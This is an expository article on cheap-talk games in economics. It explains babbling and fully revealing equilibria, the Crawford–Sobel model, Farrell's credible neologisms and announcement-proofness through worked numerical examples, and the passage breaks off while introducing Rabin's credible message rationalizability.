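# Truthful messages in cheap-talk games when communication channels are added

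## Cheap-talk games and why they have several equilibria

In game theory, cheap talk is communication that is free, non-binding and impossible for the listener to verify. A cheap-talk game has two players, a sender and a receiver. The sender has private information, which economists call the sender's type, such as a job applicant's ability, the quality of a product, or an expert's estimate of what a public project should cost. The sender sends a message about it, and the receiver then chooses an action. Both players' payoffs depend on that action and the sender's type. The message affects payoffs only through the receiver's action, so for any given action, the sender gets the same payoff from lying as from telling the truth.

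Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, reject two views that economists have held about such talk. One is that speakers have no incentive to tell the truth, and the other is that talk will lead people to an efficient outcome. Against the first, they point out that listeners act on what they hear, so a misinformed listener may make mistakes that hurt the speaker too. In their simplest example, a firm wants to give an applicant, Sally, a demanding job if her ability is high and an undemanding one if it is low. Sally wants the same. If her ability is high, the demanding job is worth 2 to her and the undemanding one 0. If it is low, the demanding job is worth 0 and the undemanding one 1. She has no reason to lie, so she states her ability and the firm believes her.

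Honest talk and a trusting response form an equilibrium here, meaning a pair of plans that neither player would want to change alone. The sender's plan fixes which message each type sends, possibly at random. The receiver's plan fixes an action for every message. The standard version for games with private information is perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, of an MIT course, defines by three conditions:

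- Each type sends only messages that are best for it, given how the receiver responds.
- After every message, the receiver chooses an action that is best given the receiver's beliefs about the type.
- For every message that some type actually sends, those beliefs follow by Bayes's rule from the sender's plan and the prior, which is the receiver's view of the type before any message.

Bayes's rule does not apply to a message that no type sends, so the receiver may hold any belief about the sender's type after such a message.

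Sally's game has a second equilibrium, in which her messages convey nothing. If the firm ignores what she says, she may as well say anything, and if her words have nothing to do with her ability, the firm is right to ignore them. It then assigns the job on the prior alone. The firm gains 1 from an able Sally in the demanding job and 3 from a less able Sally in the undemanding one, so at even odds the demanding job is worth 0.5 to it and the undemanding job 1.5, and Sally gets the undemanding job whatever her ability. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium. Sobel (2007), in *Signaling Games*, shows that every cheap-talk game with any equilibrium has a babbling one, even when the two players want exactly the same thing. Farrell and Rabin think babbling is absurd between two people who share a language, but the definition of equilibrium doesn't exclude it. The definition also doesn't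 require words to keep their ordinary meanings, because a message's meaning depends only on the sender's strategy. Sally could say "swordfish" for high ability and "sauerkraut" for low, provided the firm knew the code.

### Two small games

Sally and the firm agree on which equilibrium is better, but Lai and Lim (2018), in *Meaning and credibility in experimental cheap-talk games*, designed two laboratory games in which the players disagree. The sender is type s or type t with equal probability, and the receiver chooses L, C or R. Each cell gives the sender's payoff first and the receiver's second.

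| | L | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game 1, type s | 30, 20 | 20, 30 | 0, 8 |
| Game 1, type t | 30, 20 | 8, 0 | 20, 30 |
| Game 2, type s | 50, 20 | 20, 30 | 0, 8 |
| Game 2, type t | 10, 20 | 8, 0 | 20, 30 |

The games differ only in what the sender gets from L, so the receiver's calculation is the same in both. Let p be the probability the receiver assigns to type s. L yields 20 for certain, while C yields 30p and R yields 8p + 30(1 − p) on average. The receiver therefore does best with C when p is above 2/3, with R when p is below 5/11, and with L in between.

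Under babbling, the receiver keeps the prior, p = 1/2, at which L yields 20, C yields 15 and R yields 19. The receiver therefore chooses L after every message, so no sender type can gain by changing its message, and babbling is an equilibrium. In Game 1 the sender gets 30 whatever its type. In Game 2 type s gets 50 and type t gets 10, an average of 30. The receiver gets 20 in both games.

Now let type s say "my type is s" and type t say "my type is t", and let the receiver believe them. The receiver answers the first message with C and the second with R, and earns 30 each time. Each type gets 20 from telling the truth. Type s would get 0 by posing as t, and type t would get 8 by posing as s, so neither wants to lie. This is therefore a fully revealing equilibrium, where the receiver learns the sender's type. These payoffs are the same in Game 2, because the receiver never chooses L. Both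 types in Game 1, and type s in Game 2, would prefer L, but no message in this equilibrium leads the receiver to choose it.

On average, the sender prefers babbling (30 against 20) and the receiver prefers full revelation (30 against 20). Lai and Lim chose the numbers so that neither equilibrium would be better for both players, which rules out efficiency as a reason for subjects to settle on one of them. But while both types of sender do better under babbling in Game 1, only type s does in Game 2. Type t gets 10 from babbling and 20 from revelation there, so it wants the receiver to know the truth.

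Other equilibria fall between these two and reveal the type only in part. In Game 1, suppose type t always sends a message m′, while type s sends m′ with probability 5/6 and a different message m with probability 1/6. Only type s sends m, so the receiver answers it with C. After m′, the probability of type s is 5/11, which leaves the receiver indifferent between L and R. If the receiver then picks L with probability 2/3 and R with probability 1/3, type s expects 20 from either message and is willing to randomise, while type t expects about 26.7 from m′ and only 8 from m. (Lai and Lim print 2/19 and 17/19 for the sender's probabilities, but with the payoffs in their table the receiver is indifferent at 1/6 and 5/6.) Lai and Lim expected such equilibria to matter less in the laboratory, since players would have to arrive at precise probabilities.

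### Types along a scale

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) introduced the standard model of cheap talk, known as the Crawford–Sobel model. It deals with information that comes in degrees. In most applications, the sender's type θ is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The receiver chooses a number a, wants it to match the type, and loses (a − θ)². The sender wants the action to be a little higher, at θ + b, and loses (a − θ − b)². Both players know b, the sender's bias. Farrell and Rabin give the example of a job applicant who wants to seem somewhat abler than she is, to get a higher salary, but not so able that she lands in a job she cannot handle.

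Full revelation is impossible here. If the receiver took every message at face value, a sender of type 0.4 would report 0.4 + b. If the receiver discounted each report to allow for this, the sender would exaggerate more to compensate. This argument requires finely graded types. In an example of Wolitzky's, the type can only be 0, 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4, so the smallest exaggeration for type 0 is to claim 1/4. With a bias of 3/16, this claim reduces the sender's loss from (3/16)² to (1/16)². With a bias of 0.1, it overshoots so far that it increases the loss, so full revelation is still possible.

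On the continuous scale, talk can still inform the receiver if it is vague enough. When a type prefers the higher of two actions, every higher type does as well, so the types that bring about a given action form an interval. Call the boundaries between intervals x₀ = 0, x₁, x₂ and so on up to x_N = 1, where N is the number of intervals. A receiver who learns only that θ lies between xₙ₋₁ and xₙ chooses the midpoint, (xₙ₋₁ + xₙ)/2. A sender whose type falls exactly on the boundary xₙ must be indifferent between the action below and the action above, since otherwise types just to one side of the boundary would switch messages. The sender's losses are symmetric, so indifference means that the boundary type's favourite action lies halfway between the two:

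xₙ + b = ½ [ (xₙ₋₁ + xₙ)/2 + (xₙ + xₙ₊₁)/2 ]

Rearranging gives

xₙ₊₁ − xₙ = (xₙ − xₙ₋₁) + 4b

Each interval is 4b longer than the one below it. High claims, which senders are tempted to make falsely, are the least precise in equilibrium.

The interval lengths must add up to 1. If the first interval has length x₁, then N intervals have total length N·x₁ + 2bN(N − 1), so they fit only if 2bN(N − 1) is less than 1. When b = 0.1, this expression equals 0.4 for two intervals and 1.2 for three, so the most informative equilibrium has two intervals. Solving 2x₁ + 0.4 = 1 puts the boundary between them at 0.3. The receiver chooses 0.15 after the message sent by types below 0.3 and 0.65 after the message sent by types above it. A sender of type 0.3 would ideally have the receiver choose 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both actions. The other equilibrium outcome is babbling, with a single interval and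 the action 0.5.

A smaller bias allows more intervals. A bias of 0.05 allows up to three and a bias of 0.01 up to seven, while at 0.25 or above the only equilibrium is babbling. Sobel and Crawford proved that, for a wider class of preferences, there is a largest possible number of intervals and an equilibrium exists for every number from one up to it. Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected errors in their existence proof, and the theorem still holds.

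Applied work usually assumes that players reach the equilibrium with the most intervals. At b = 0.1, the receiver's expected loss is about 0.031 with two intervals and about 0.083 under babbling. The sender's expected loss is higher than the receiver's by b² = 0.01 in both equilibria, so before the sender learns the type, both players prefer two intervals. Chen, Kartik and Sobel (2008), in *Selecting Cheap-Talk Equilibria*, do not find this a compelling reason to expect the two-interval equilibrium, because the sender speaks after learning the type, and different types prefer different equilibria. A sender of type 0.4 most prefers the action 0.5, which is the action under babbling, but gets 0.65 with two intervals. Every type between 0.225 and 0.475, a quarter of all senders, prefers babbling.

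### Senders who want the same thing whatever their type

In all these examples, messages convey information because different types want different actions. In a second version of Farrell and Rabin's hiring story, the demanding job pays better and performance is hard to monitor, so Sally wants the job whether or not she is able. If some message secured the demanding job, she would send it in either case, and the firm would learn nothing. Sobel states more generally that if all types rank the receiver's actions in the same way and are never indifferent, the receiver takes only one action in equilibrium.

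An exception can arise when the sender is indifferent between messages. Suppose the sender's payoff from any given response by the receiver is the same whatever the sender's type. All the messages in use must then bring the sender the same payoff, because if one brought more, every type would switch to it. The sender therefore neither gains nor loses by telling the truth. Wolitzky takes an example from Chakraborty and Harbaugh. A seller has two goods, each worth some amount between 0 and 1 to a buyer, with every value equally likely. The seller knows both values and wants only to make a sale. The buyer will buy at most one good and has an alternative whose value is also equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Without talk, either good is worth 1/2 to the buyer on average, and the buyer buys half the time. If the seller truthfully names the better good, its average value is 2/3 and the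 chance of a sale rises to 2/3.

Both players gain from this talk, but the seller has no strict reason to name the right good, because naming the wrong one would produce a sale just as often. Wolitzky doubts that such equilibria are robust. If the seller privately had even a slight preference for selling one of the goods, that preference would seem to determine the message, regardless of the goods' values. He leaves the question open. Truth-telling in Games 1 and 2 is more robust, because the receiver's response to a lie would lower the sender's payoff by 12 or 20 points.

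### Why refinements for costly signals discard nothing

Games with costly signals also have many equilibria, and theorists have had considerable success in narrowing them down with refinements, which are further conditions that discard some equilibria as implausible. The usual setting is Spence's model of education, in which able workers study to set themselves apart from less able ones, who find study harder. Cho and Kreps's intuitive criterion applies to signals that nobody sends in equilibrium. If some level of education is so arduous for a less able worker that no wage could make up for it, an employer who unexpectedly meets an applicant with that education should assign no probability to the applicant being less able. The criterion rules out equilibria that depend on the employer believing otherwise. In the standard version of Spence's model, a stronger condition of the same kind reduces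 a continuum of equilibrium outcomes to one.

These conditions rule out no equilibrium outcomes in cheap-talk games, because they restrict what the receiver may believe after an unsent message, and any equilibrium outcome can arise with every message in use. Take the fully revealing equilibrium of Game 1 and add a third message, "I won't tell you my type". Type t still says "my type is t", while type s tosses a coin between "my type is s" and the refusal. A receiver who hears the refusal concludes by Bayes's rule that the sender is of type s, and chooses C. Type s gets 20 from either message, so it is willing to randomize. Type t would get 8 by refusing, so it keeps telling the truth. All three messages are now in use and each type gets the same payoff as before, so the intuitive criterion does not rule out this equilibrium. In the babbling equilibrium, both types can simply pick one of the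 three messages at random.

Sobel, Chen and colleagues, and Lai and Lim all give versions of this argument, which applies directly when senders gain a new way to speak. A new costless message can always serve as a synonym for an old one, so adding it never eliminates an equilibrium outcome. Neither the definition of equilibrium nor the refinements designed for costly signals give any reason to suspect that full revelation in Game 1 would break down once senders could decline to answer.

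The suspicion is still reasonable. In the coin-toss equilibrium, the receiver treats a plain refusal to answer as a confession to being type s. Farrell and Rabin, discussing a similar game, call such readings weird, though logically consistent, and hold that people who share English would understand the refusal as simply a refusal. According to Lai and Lim, Farrell had also argued that people with even a mild preference for short and simple messages would not randomise among synonyms, so some messages would stay unused. His proposal, the credible neologism, starts from the literal meaning of an unused message.

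### Ways of adding a channel

A cheap-talk game can change in ways other than gaining a new message. In *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk*, Kartik (2003) observes that real communication usually runs through several channels at once, and that misrepresentation directly lowers the sender's payoff in some of them. A channel here is any opportunity to send a message, with its own rules about who hears it and what follows. Theorists have studied at least six ways of adding one. Each changes a different part of the game, so whether truthful messages survive has to be tested separately for each.

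- The sender gets a new message, and everything else stays as it was. Since the old equilibrium outcomes all survive, a test has to say what a receiver should make of words that had no use before.

- The players get another round of talk. Sobel notes that further rounds can enlarge the set of equilibrium outcomes. They also let players reopen a question that the first round seemed to settle, so a test has to ask whether they would want to.

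- A mediator or a noisy line comes between the players. The sender reports to a third party who passes on only part of the report, or speaks over a line that sometimes garbles the words. This too can make new outcomes possible. The test is whether the sender would report honestly to the mediator, given what the mediator passes on, and whether the receiver would act on the result.

- Someone else listens in. The sender now has to weigh two audiences' reactions to the same words. Gyarmathy and Lukyanov (2025), in *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps*, give an example with costly messages, in which members of two mutually suspicious groups can send private reassurances. The reassurances make conflict less likely to start. A small chance that they leak creates a public record, after which the groups can settle into permanent peace or permanent conflict.

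- A second informed sender speaks. The receiver can compare the two reports and respond to a mismatch with an action that both senders dislike. Honest reporting by both is an equilibrium if each prefers the receiver's response to the truth over the response to a mismatch, whatever the type, so the test turns on whether the receiver has a credible response of that kind.

- The sender can offer evidence. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats this as the other main family of communication models beside cheap talk: senders can withhold information but cannot lie. Which messages are available now depends on the type. In Sobel's example a pianist with a piano at hand can prove that her skill reaches a certain level, though not that it goes no higher, since she might be playing badly on purpose. If every type wants to seem as good as possible, the best type proves its quality, the next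 best then has reason to do the same, and so on down the scale until silence itself is revealing. The receiver's test is therefore to ask what each type could have shown.

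## Testing an equilibrium with one new message

The smallest of these changes is adding a single new message. In *Meaning and Credibility in Cheap-Talk Games*, Farrell (1993) proposed the first refinement designed for this change. He calls an unused message a neologism and asks when a receiver who unexpectedly hears one should believe it.

His answer rests on two assumptions. First, the players share a language before the game begins, so the receiver understands the literal meaning of an unexpected message. In Farrell and Rabin's summary, the receiver may disbelieve a message but will not fail to understand it. Second, the language is rich enough that, for every nonempty set K of types, some message that no type sends in equilibrium literally means "my type is in K".

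The test then goes as follows.

1. Fix an equilibrium and write down what each type gets in it.
2. Choose a set K and suppose that the receiver believes the message "my type is in K". The receiver rules out all other types, leaves the relative probabilities of the types in K as they were in the prior, and takes the best action given that belief.
3. Check that every type in K gets strictly more from this action than from the equilibrium.
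4. Check that no type outside K gets more from it than from the equilibrium.
5. Repeat for every other K.

If some K passes steps 3 and 4, the message is a credible neologism and Farrell rejects the equilibrium. If none does, the equilibrium is neologism-proof. Baliga and Sjöström (2006), in *Durable Cheap Talk Equilibria*, write the two conditions as inequalities. Let B(K) be the receiver's best reply to the message, A(θ) the action that type θ brings about in equilibrium, and u(a, θ) the payoff of type θ from action a. The neologism is credible if

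u(B(K), θ) > u(A(θ), θ) for every θ in K, and

u(B(K), θ) ≤ u(A(θ), θ) for every θ outside K.

Under these conditions, if the receiver believes the message, all the types in K want to send it and no other type does, so Bayes's rule leads the receiver to exactly that belief. The first inequality has to be strict because otherwise a type could overturn an equilibrium merely by rewording what it already tells the receiver.

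### The verdicts on Games 1 and 2

With two types there are three sets to try: {s}, {t} and {s, t}. "I won't tell you my type" literally means that the type is s or t, so a receiver who believes it keeps the prior and chooses L. For each message, the table gives the reply of a receiver who believes it and the resulting payoffs to types s and t.

| Message | Reply | Game 1: s, t | Game 2: s, t |
|---|---|---|---|
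| "My type is s" | C | 20, 8 | 20, 8 |
| "My type is t" | R | 0, 20 | 0, 20 |
| "I won't tell you my type" | L | 30, 30 | 50, 10 |

Under full revelation, both types get 20 in either game. In Game 1, refusing to answer raises both to 30. Since the refusal is meant for both types, there is no other type that might misuse it, so full revelation fails the test. Babbling passes because it already gives each type 30, the most that type can get from any action.

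The partly revealing equilibrium of Game 1 fails as well. Type s expects 20 in it and type t about 26.7, and both would get 30 by refusing to answer. (Lai and Lim state in a footnote that such equilibria pass the test exactly when babbling does, but these payoffs contradict that for Game 1.)

In Game 2 the results are reversed. A refusal would give type s 50 but type t only 10, so it attracts only type s, one of the two types it describes. A receiver who works this out will answer with C, which gives type s 20, as before. The other two messages would also leave the types they name at 20, so full revelation is neologism-proof. Babbling, which gives type s 50 and type t 10, is not neologism-proof, because type t can say "my type is t" and get 20, while type s would get 0 by saying so.

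The receiver in Game 1 would like to stop the sender from refusing, for example by announcing in advance that any refusal will count as an admission of being type s. Farrell and Rabin consider a similar commitment in a game where Sally knows which of two tasks is worth doing. The firm can hire her for a particular task or, at a higher salary, as a manager who picks the task herself. Farrell and Rabin agree that the firm would like to commit to hiring her for the first task unless she asks for the second. But if the commitment isn't binding, the firm does better by not carrying out the threat once she has declined to answer. In Game 1, a receiver who believes the refusal and chooses C anyway expects 15 instead of 20.

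Restricting what the sender can say would work better. Lai and Lim analyse a version of Game 1 in which the only messages are "my type is s" and "my type is t". Full revelation uses both messages, leaving no neologism, so it passes trivially. Babbling also passes. Once the sender can also decline to answer, only babbling passes. In Game 2, full revelation passes with either set of messages because type t wants the receiver to know its type.

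### The verdict on types along a scale

In the Crawford–Sobel model, K can be any set of types, but most sets need no checking. The types that prefer a given new action to every equilibrium action form an interval. A new message can credibly bring about that action only if K, the set of types it names, is exactly this interval, and if the receiver's response, the interval's midpoint, is that same action.

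Take babbling with a bias of 0.1, where the receiver always chooses 0.5. A receiver who believes "my type is below k" chooses k/2. The type at k has to be indifferent between k/2 and 0.5, since otherwise either some types just below k would not gain or some types just above it would. This type's favourite action, k + 0.1, must therefore lie halfway between the two:

k + 0.1 = ½ (k/2 + 0.5)

Hence 0.75k = 0.15, so k = 0.2. The receiver answers "my type is below 0.2" with the action 0.1. A sender of type 0.2 would like 0.3, which is 0.2 away from both 0.1 and 0.5. Every lower type strictly prefers 0.1 and every higher type prefers 0.5, so the message is credible and babbling fails the test.

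The cut-off has to be exact. If the sender said "my type is below 0.3", the receiver would choose 0.15, but types between 0.225 and 0.3 would prefer 0.5, which violates the first condition. If the sender said "my type is below 0.1", the receiver would choose 0.05. All types up to 0.175 prefer that to 0.5, so those between 0.1 and 0.175 would lie, which violates the second condition. There is another credible neologism against babbling at the upper end of the scale, "my type is above 0.533" (rounded), and the receiver would respond to it by choosing about 0.767.

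In the two-interval equilibrium, types below 0.3 get the action 0.15 and types above it get 0.65. A receiver who believes "my type is above k" chooses (1 + k)/2, and the type at k must be indifferent between that and 0.65:

k + 0.1 = ½ [ (1 + k)/2 + 0.65 ]

This gives 0.75k = 0.475, so k is about 0.633 and the receiver's answer about 0.817. The type at the cut-off would like 0.733, which is about 0.083 from either action. Types above it strictly gain from the message and types below it do not want to send it. The two-interval equilibrium therefore fails too, and since the only other outcome at this bias is babbling, no equilibrium is neologism-proof. (A second message, "my type is between 0.075 and 0.325", would also be credible against the two-interval equilibrium. The receiver would answer it with 0.2.)

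The trouble at the top of the scale is general. A sender of type 1 would like the action 1.1 but gets 0.65, because it shares a message with every type down to 0.3. It would rather set itself apart, and types far enough below it do not want to follow. If a is the highest action in an equilibrium, the same calculation puts the cut-off for a credible claim to be high at

k = (1 + 2a − 4b)/3

In every equilibrium with two or more intervals, the top interval is longer than 4b, and the cut-off falls inside it. Under babbling a is 1/2, and the cut-off is above zero whenever b is below 1/2. So with any smaller bias, some group of high types can overturn every equilibrium. The survey *Aggregative Approach to Cheap Talk Credibilty* credits Farrell with showing that no equilibrium of this model is neologism-proof, and it counts this as a substantial limitation, since applied work mostly uses this version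 of the model. (With a bias of 1/2 or more babbling does pass, because any claim to be above some level would also tempt types below it.)

### Statements about types and statements about plans

Farrell and Rabin call a message self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it when it is true and only then. A credible neologism is self-signalling because the types that would gain from it are the types it names. A second property matters when people talk about what they are going to do. A message is self-committing if, once the listener believes it, the speaker has reason to do what it says. This property does not apply to statements about types, such as Sally's ability, which is fixed before she speaks.

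Farrell and Rabin first illustrate the two properties with Susan and Roberto, who want to eat together and can choose among several restaurants. If they meet at one of the three good ones, each gets 3. Susan says, "I'm off to Eatery 2." She wants Roberto to believe this if and only if she is really going there, so the message is self-signalling. If she thinks he believes it, she expects to find him at Eatery 2 and wants to go there, so it is also self-committing.

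Suppose Susan and Roberto face a prisoner's dilemma in which each chooses high or low effort in a joint project. They get 7 each if both choose high and 6 each if both choose low. If only one chooses high, that one gets 5 and the other gets 8. Susan would like Roberto to believe that she will work hard whatever she plans to do, so her promise to work hard is not self-signalling. It is not self-committing either, because she does better with low effort whatever he does. Roberto has no reason to work hard even if he believes her.

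In the stag hunt, a statement can be self-committing without being self-signalling. Two hunters, Artemis and Calliope, each decide whether to hunt stag or rabbits. Both get 9 if both hunt stag and 7 if both hunt rabbits. If only one hunts stag, she gets 0 and the other gets 8. If Artemis says she will hunt stag and thinks Calliope believes her, she expects Calliope to hunt stag too. Artemis then gets 9 from hunting stag and 8 from hunting rabbits, so the statement is self-committing. But if Artemis intends to hunt rabbits, she still wants Calliope to hunt stag, because without competition for the rabbits she gets 8 instead of 7. The statement is therefore not self-signalling, and Robert Aumann argued in 1990 that Calliope should give it no credence.

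Farrell and Rabin accept that this argument has force but suspect that talk would still do much to help the hunters coordinate on hunting stag. They make a similar point about two firms that could raise prices by restricting output. An invitation to collude is not self-signalling, because each firm wants its rival to cut output whatever it plans to do itself. Antitrust law still discourages such talk, and Farrell and Rabin think experience supports the law.

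Whether the sender chooses the message before or after the action seems to matter. *Pre-Play Communications And Credibility* (Charness, 1998) tested Aumann's conjecture experimentally and rejected it when senders chose their message first. When the receiver knew that the sender had already chosen an action, messages lost credibility and the results were statistically indistinguishable from those without any message. This makes sense if we treat an action already chosen as private information. The action cannot respond to what Calliope believes, so self-commitment no longer applies, and she can only ask whether Artemis would say the same thing if it were false.

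### Whether there are unused messages

Farrell's test requires a neologism for every K, but the definition of equilibrium does not guarantee one. Farrell relies on people's preference for short and simple messages, which would leave some messages unused. Lai and Lim accept that he does not fully formalise this, and they treat it partly as an empirical matter, because if people did use all available messages, adding "I won't tell you my type" to a game should not change how they play.

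Researchers also disagree about how far to extend the assumption. Kawagoe and Takizawa (2008) studied a game of the same kind as Game 1 with two messages, both used under full revelation. They held that only babbling survives, as it would if the sender had a third message. Lai and Lim do not count a message that the sender cannot send against an equilibrium, so for them both outcomes survive. As a result, Kawagoe and Takizawa attribute the honest behaviour that both teams observed to people communicating more than theory predicts, while Lai and Lim regard it as consistent with the theory. Lai and Lim's reading is more useful for a question about added channels because it makes an equilibrium's survival depend on what the sender can actually say.

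The test also assumes a shared language, though Farrell suggests that it might have some force without one. Lai and Lim develop this idea for players who have used two meaningless symbols long enough for each to stand for one type. A third symbol, "&", then becomes available. Lai and Lim conjecture that the receiver, not knowing what it means, at first ignores it and chooses L. In Game 1 both types gain from that, so both begin to send "&". The symbol comes to mean "either type", and L is the best response to it. In Game 2 only type s gains, so the receiver learns that "&" comes from type s and switches to C. Type s then has no reason to use the symbol. These outcomes match Farrell's conclusions, but the argument depends on the receiver's first reaction. A shared language may also be less reliable than it seems. In the experiment *Fragile Meaning* (2024), players who could not be sure that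 meaningful messages were available tended towards ignoring messages, even though they agreed on the best action in every case.

Even with a perfectly shared language, the test does not ensure that the messages in use are literally true. Types s and t in Game 2 could swap their messages, just as Sally could use code words, and this fully revealing equilibrium would pass for the same reasons. Blume (2021), in *Meaning in Communication Games*, points out that Farrell's credible neologisms are truthful statements but serve only to reject equilibria. The test does not constrain which messages the sender uses in an equilibrium that passes. It can therefore support a prediction that the receiver will learn the sender's type, but predicting that the sender will state it in plain English requires a further assumption.

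### Games in which no equilibrium survives

Every equilibrium in the Crawford–Sobel model fails this test, and the result does not depend on having a continuum of types. Blume gives an example with two equally likely types, t₁ and t₂, and three actions. As before, the sender's payoff comes first.

| | a₁ | a₂ | a₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type t₁ | 3, 3 | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |
| Type t₂ | 0, 0 | −1, 3 | 1, 2 |

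With no information, the receiver chooses a₃, which yields a certain payoff of 2, while either other action yields 1.5 on average. Full revelation is not an equilibrium, because type t₂ would get −1 by telling the truth and 0 by claiming to be t₁. The receiver therefore chooses a₃ in every equilibrium. But "my type is t₁" is a credible neologism against that outcome, because it would raise t₁'s payoff from 1 to 3 and lower t₂'s from 1 to 0. The only equilibrium outcome therefore fails the test.

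Farrell acknowledged in his original paper that some games have no neologism-proof equilibrium. Lai and Lim keep the test despite this. They point to applied work that has relied on it for sharper predictions, and ask how well it predicts behaviour in games where it does select an equilibrium. In their experiment, subjects played full revelation more often where it was neologism-proof. This is a fair defence for Games 1 and 2, but it is little help in predicting what happens in the game with a bias of 0.1. Other theorists have changed the definition of a credible message, for example by letting the sender announce what every type would say.

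### When everyone foresees the deviation

The failure of Blume's game also illustrates a deeper objection, known as the Stiglitz critique after the economist Joseph Stiglitz. Farrell's fourth step compares what a type outside K would get from the new message with what it gets from its old one, assuming that the receiver answers the old message as before. The neologism in this game is credible only under that assumption. If the receiver expects type t₁ to send the new message, anyone who sends the old one must be type t₂, and the receiver should answer it with a₂. Type t₂ then gets −1 from the old message instead of 1, so it would rather say "my type is t₁" and get 0. If both types say this, the receiver learns nothing from it and goes back to a₃.

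Baliga and Sjöström answer a version of this critique, directed at their own test, in which the receiver can follow up a message with more questions. They treat the test as a proof by contradiction. They assume that an equilibrium is a reasonable prediction and that the receiver believes what its messages convey. If someone could then profitably upset the equilibrium, and foreseeing this leads to a contradiction, they give up the assumption that the equilibrium was reasonable. The same reasoning can defend Farrell's test. It justifies rejecting an equilibrium without predicting where the players will end up, and Blume's game has no other equilibrium outcome for them to move to.

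Blume's own proposal, language equilibrium, continues the reasoning until it settles. It starts from the messages' literal meanings and has the sender and receiver respond to each other in turn, setting aside any message that falls out of use. In this game, both types end up sending the message that literally refers to a₁, and the receiver responds with a₃. The message is no longer used in its literal sense, but the process yields a prediction, whereas Farrell's test rejects every equilibrium.

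The critique does not make the new message unreliable in Games 1 and 2. In Game 1, both types switch from full revelation to the refusal, so no type stays silent and the receiver has no silence to reinterpret. In Game 2, once type t says "my type is t", the receiver infers that a silent sender is type s and chooses C. Type s's payoff falls from 50 to 20, but it would get only 0 by claiming to be t, so type t's claim is still reliable. The players have moved from babbling to full revelation, which is itself an equilibrium.

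In the model with a bias of 0.1, suppose the receiver repeatedly adjusts to what senders did last, and each type then picks its best message again. Play starts from babbling, and types below 0.2 make the new claim "my type is below 0.2". The remaining types average 0.6, so the receiver answers silence with 0.6 instead of 0.5. Types between 0.2 and 0.25 find that too high and join in the claim, which is then no longer literally true of everyone who makes it. The receiver adjusts again, the cut-off moves to 0.275, and it eventually settles at 0.3, the boundary of the two-interval equilibrium. Anticipating these adjustments changes what the claim means but does not restore babbling.

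The claim that upsets the two-interval equilibrium does so only temporarily. When types above 0.633 start sending a new message, the message they used to share comes only from types between 0.3 and 0.633, and the receiver lowers its answer to that message from 0.65 to about 0.467. Types just below 0.3 now prefer the old upper message, while some types just below 0.633 switch to the new one. After one round, the cut-offs have moved from 0.3 and 0.633 to about 0.208 and 0.542. They keep falling, and after six rounds no type sends the lowest message. The boundary between the two remaining messages settles at 0.3, which restores the two-interval equilibrium with different messages. Under this rule of adjustment, Farrell's objection to babbling still holds when everyone anticipates the new message, but his objection to the two-interval equilibrium does not.

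## Stricter and looser tests of a credible message

Farrell's test rejects both equilibria of the model with a bias of 0.1, but in other games it rejects too few. The following game, a simplified variant of one by Baliga and Sjöström, has two equally likely types, a and b. The sender's payoff comes first.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type a | 3, 4 | 2, 0 | 1, 3 |
| Type b | 2, 0 | 3, 4 | 1, 3 |

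Under babbling the receiver chooses C, which gives it 3 for certain, while A and B would give it 2 on average. If each type truthfully says what it is, the receiver chooses A for type a and B for type b. Each type then gets 3 instead of 1, and the receiver gets 4 instead of 3. Neither type wants to lie, since lying would give it only 2. Babbling is nonetheless neologism-proof. A receiver who believes "my type is a" chooses A, which gives type b 2 instead of the 1 it gets from babbling, so type b would make the claim too. Type a would likewise claim "my type is b", and after "I won't tell you my type" the receiver still chooses C.

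### Announcing a whole plan

In this argument, type b poses as type a only because it would otherwise get its babbling payoff. It would rather say "my type is b" if the receiver would believe that too. So the sender has to convey both its own type and how the other type would talk. *Refining Cheap-Talk Equilibria* (Matthews, Okuno-Fujiwara and Postlewaite, 1991) allows such messages and calls them announcements. In this game, the sender would announce, "If I were a I would say so, and if I were b I would say so. I am a."

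Formally, an announcement has three parts: a set D of deviating types, a plan δ that assigns a message to each type in D, and the message the sender actually sends. A receiver who believes it attributes each message to the types that the plan assigns to it, with their prior relative probabilities, and takes the best action for that group. In Baliga and Sjöström's statement of the definition, the announcement is credible if

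- every type in D gets strictly more from the action its message brings about than from the equilibrium,
- no type outside D would gain by sending any of the plan's messages, and
- no type in D would do better with a message that the plan assigns to other types.

The first two conditions are Farrell's inequalities, applied to several messages at once. If all types in D send the same message, the third condition holds automatically and the announcement is a neologism. Any equilibrium that Farrell's test rejects therefore fails this test too. In the game above, D contains both types, each gets 3 instead of 1, and each prefers its own message to the other's (3 against 2), so babbling fails. Full revelation passes because it already gives both types the most they can get. The results for Games 1 and 2 do not change, since no announcement upsets babbling in Game 1 or full revelation in Game 2.

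An equilibrium is strongly announcement-proof if it withstands every announcement that meets these three conditions. The ordinary test is more lenient because an announcement must also meet a fourth condition to count against an equilibrium: no type that takes part may prefer what it would get from a rival announcement that meets the first three. Otherwise, the receiver would presumably wonder why the sender had not made the announcement it preferred.

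The difference matters when types have competing partners. Suppose that three types get 2 each from babbling, and that any two of them can credibly make a joint claim that shuts out the third:

| Joint claim | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I am 1 or 3" | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| "I am 1 or 2" | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| "I am 2 or 3" | 2 | 4 | 5 |

If these are the only announcements that meet the first three conditions, babbling is not strongly announcement-proof, since each claim upsets it. But in every pair, the partner who gets 4 could get 5 from a different claim, so none of the three meets the fourth condition and babbling passes the ordinary test.

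Matthews and his co-authors also proposed a weak version, and they presented the three versions as nested, with the weak one the most lenient. Conlon (1997), in *Coordination and weak announcement proofness*, showed that it is not always more lenient than the ordinary test. In its favour, he found that in the simple games Matthews and his co-authors study, the weak version usually selects the equilibrium that is better for everyone than all the others, if there is one.

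### What a rational receiver has to believe

Both Farrell's test and announcements start from an equilibrium and look for a message that would upset it. In *Communication between rational agents* (1990), Matthew Rabin dropped that starting point, which requires each player to guess the other's plan correctly. He assumes only that both players are rational, know this about each other, and share a rich language. He then asks which statements the receiver can safely act on. Behavior is credible message rationalizable if rational players might choose it, given that the receiver acts on those statements.

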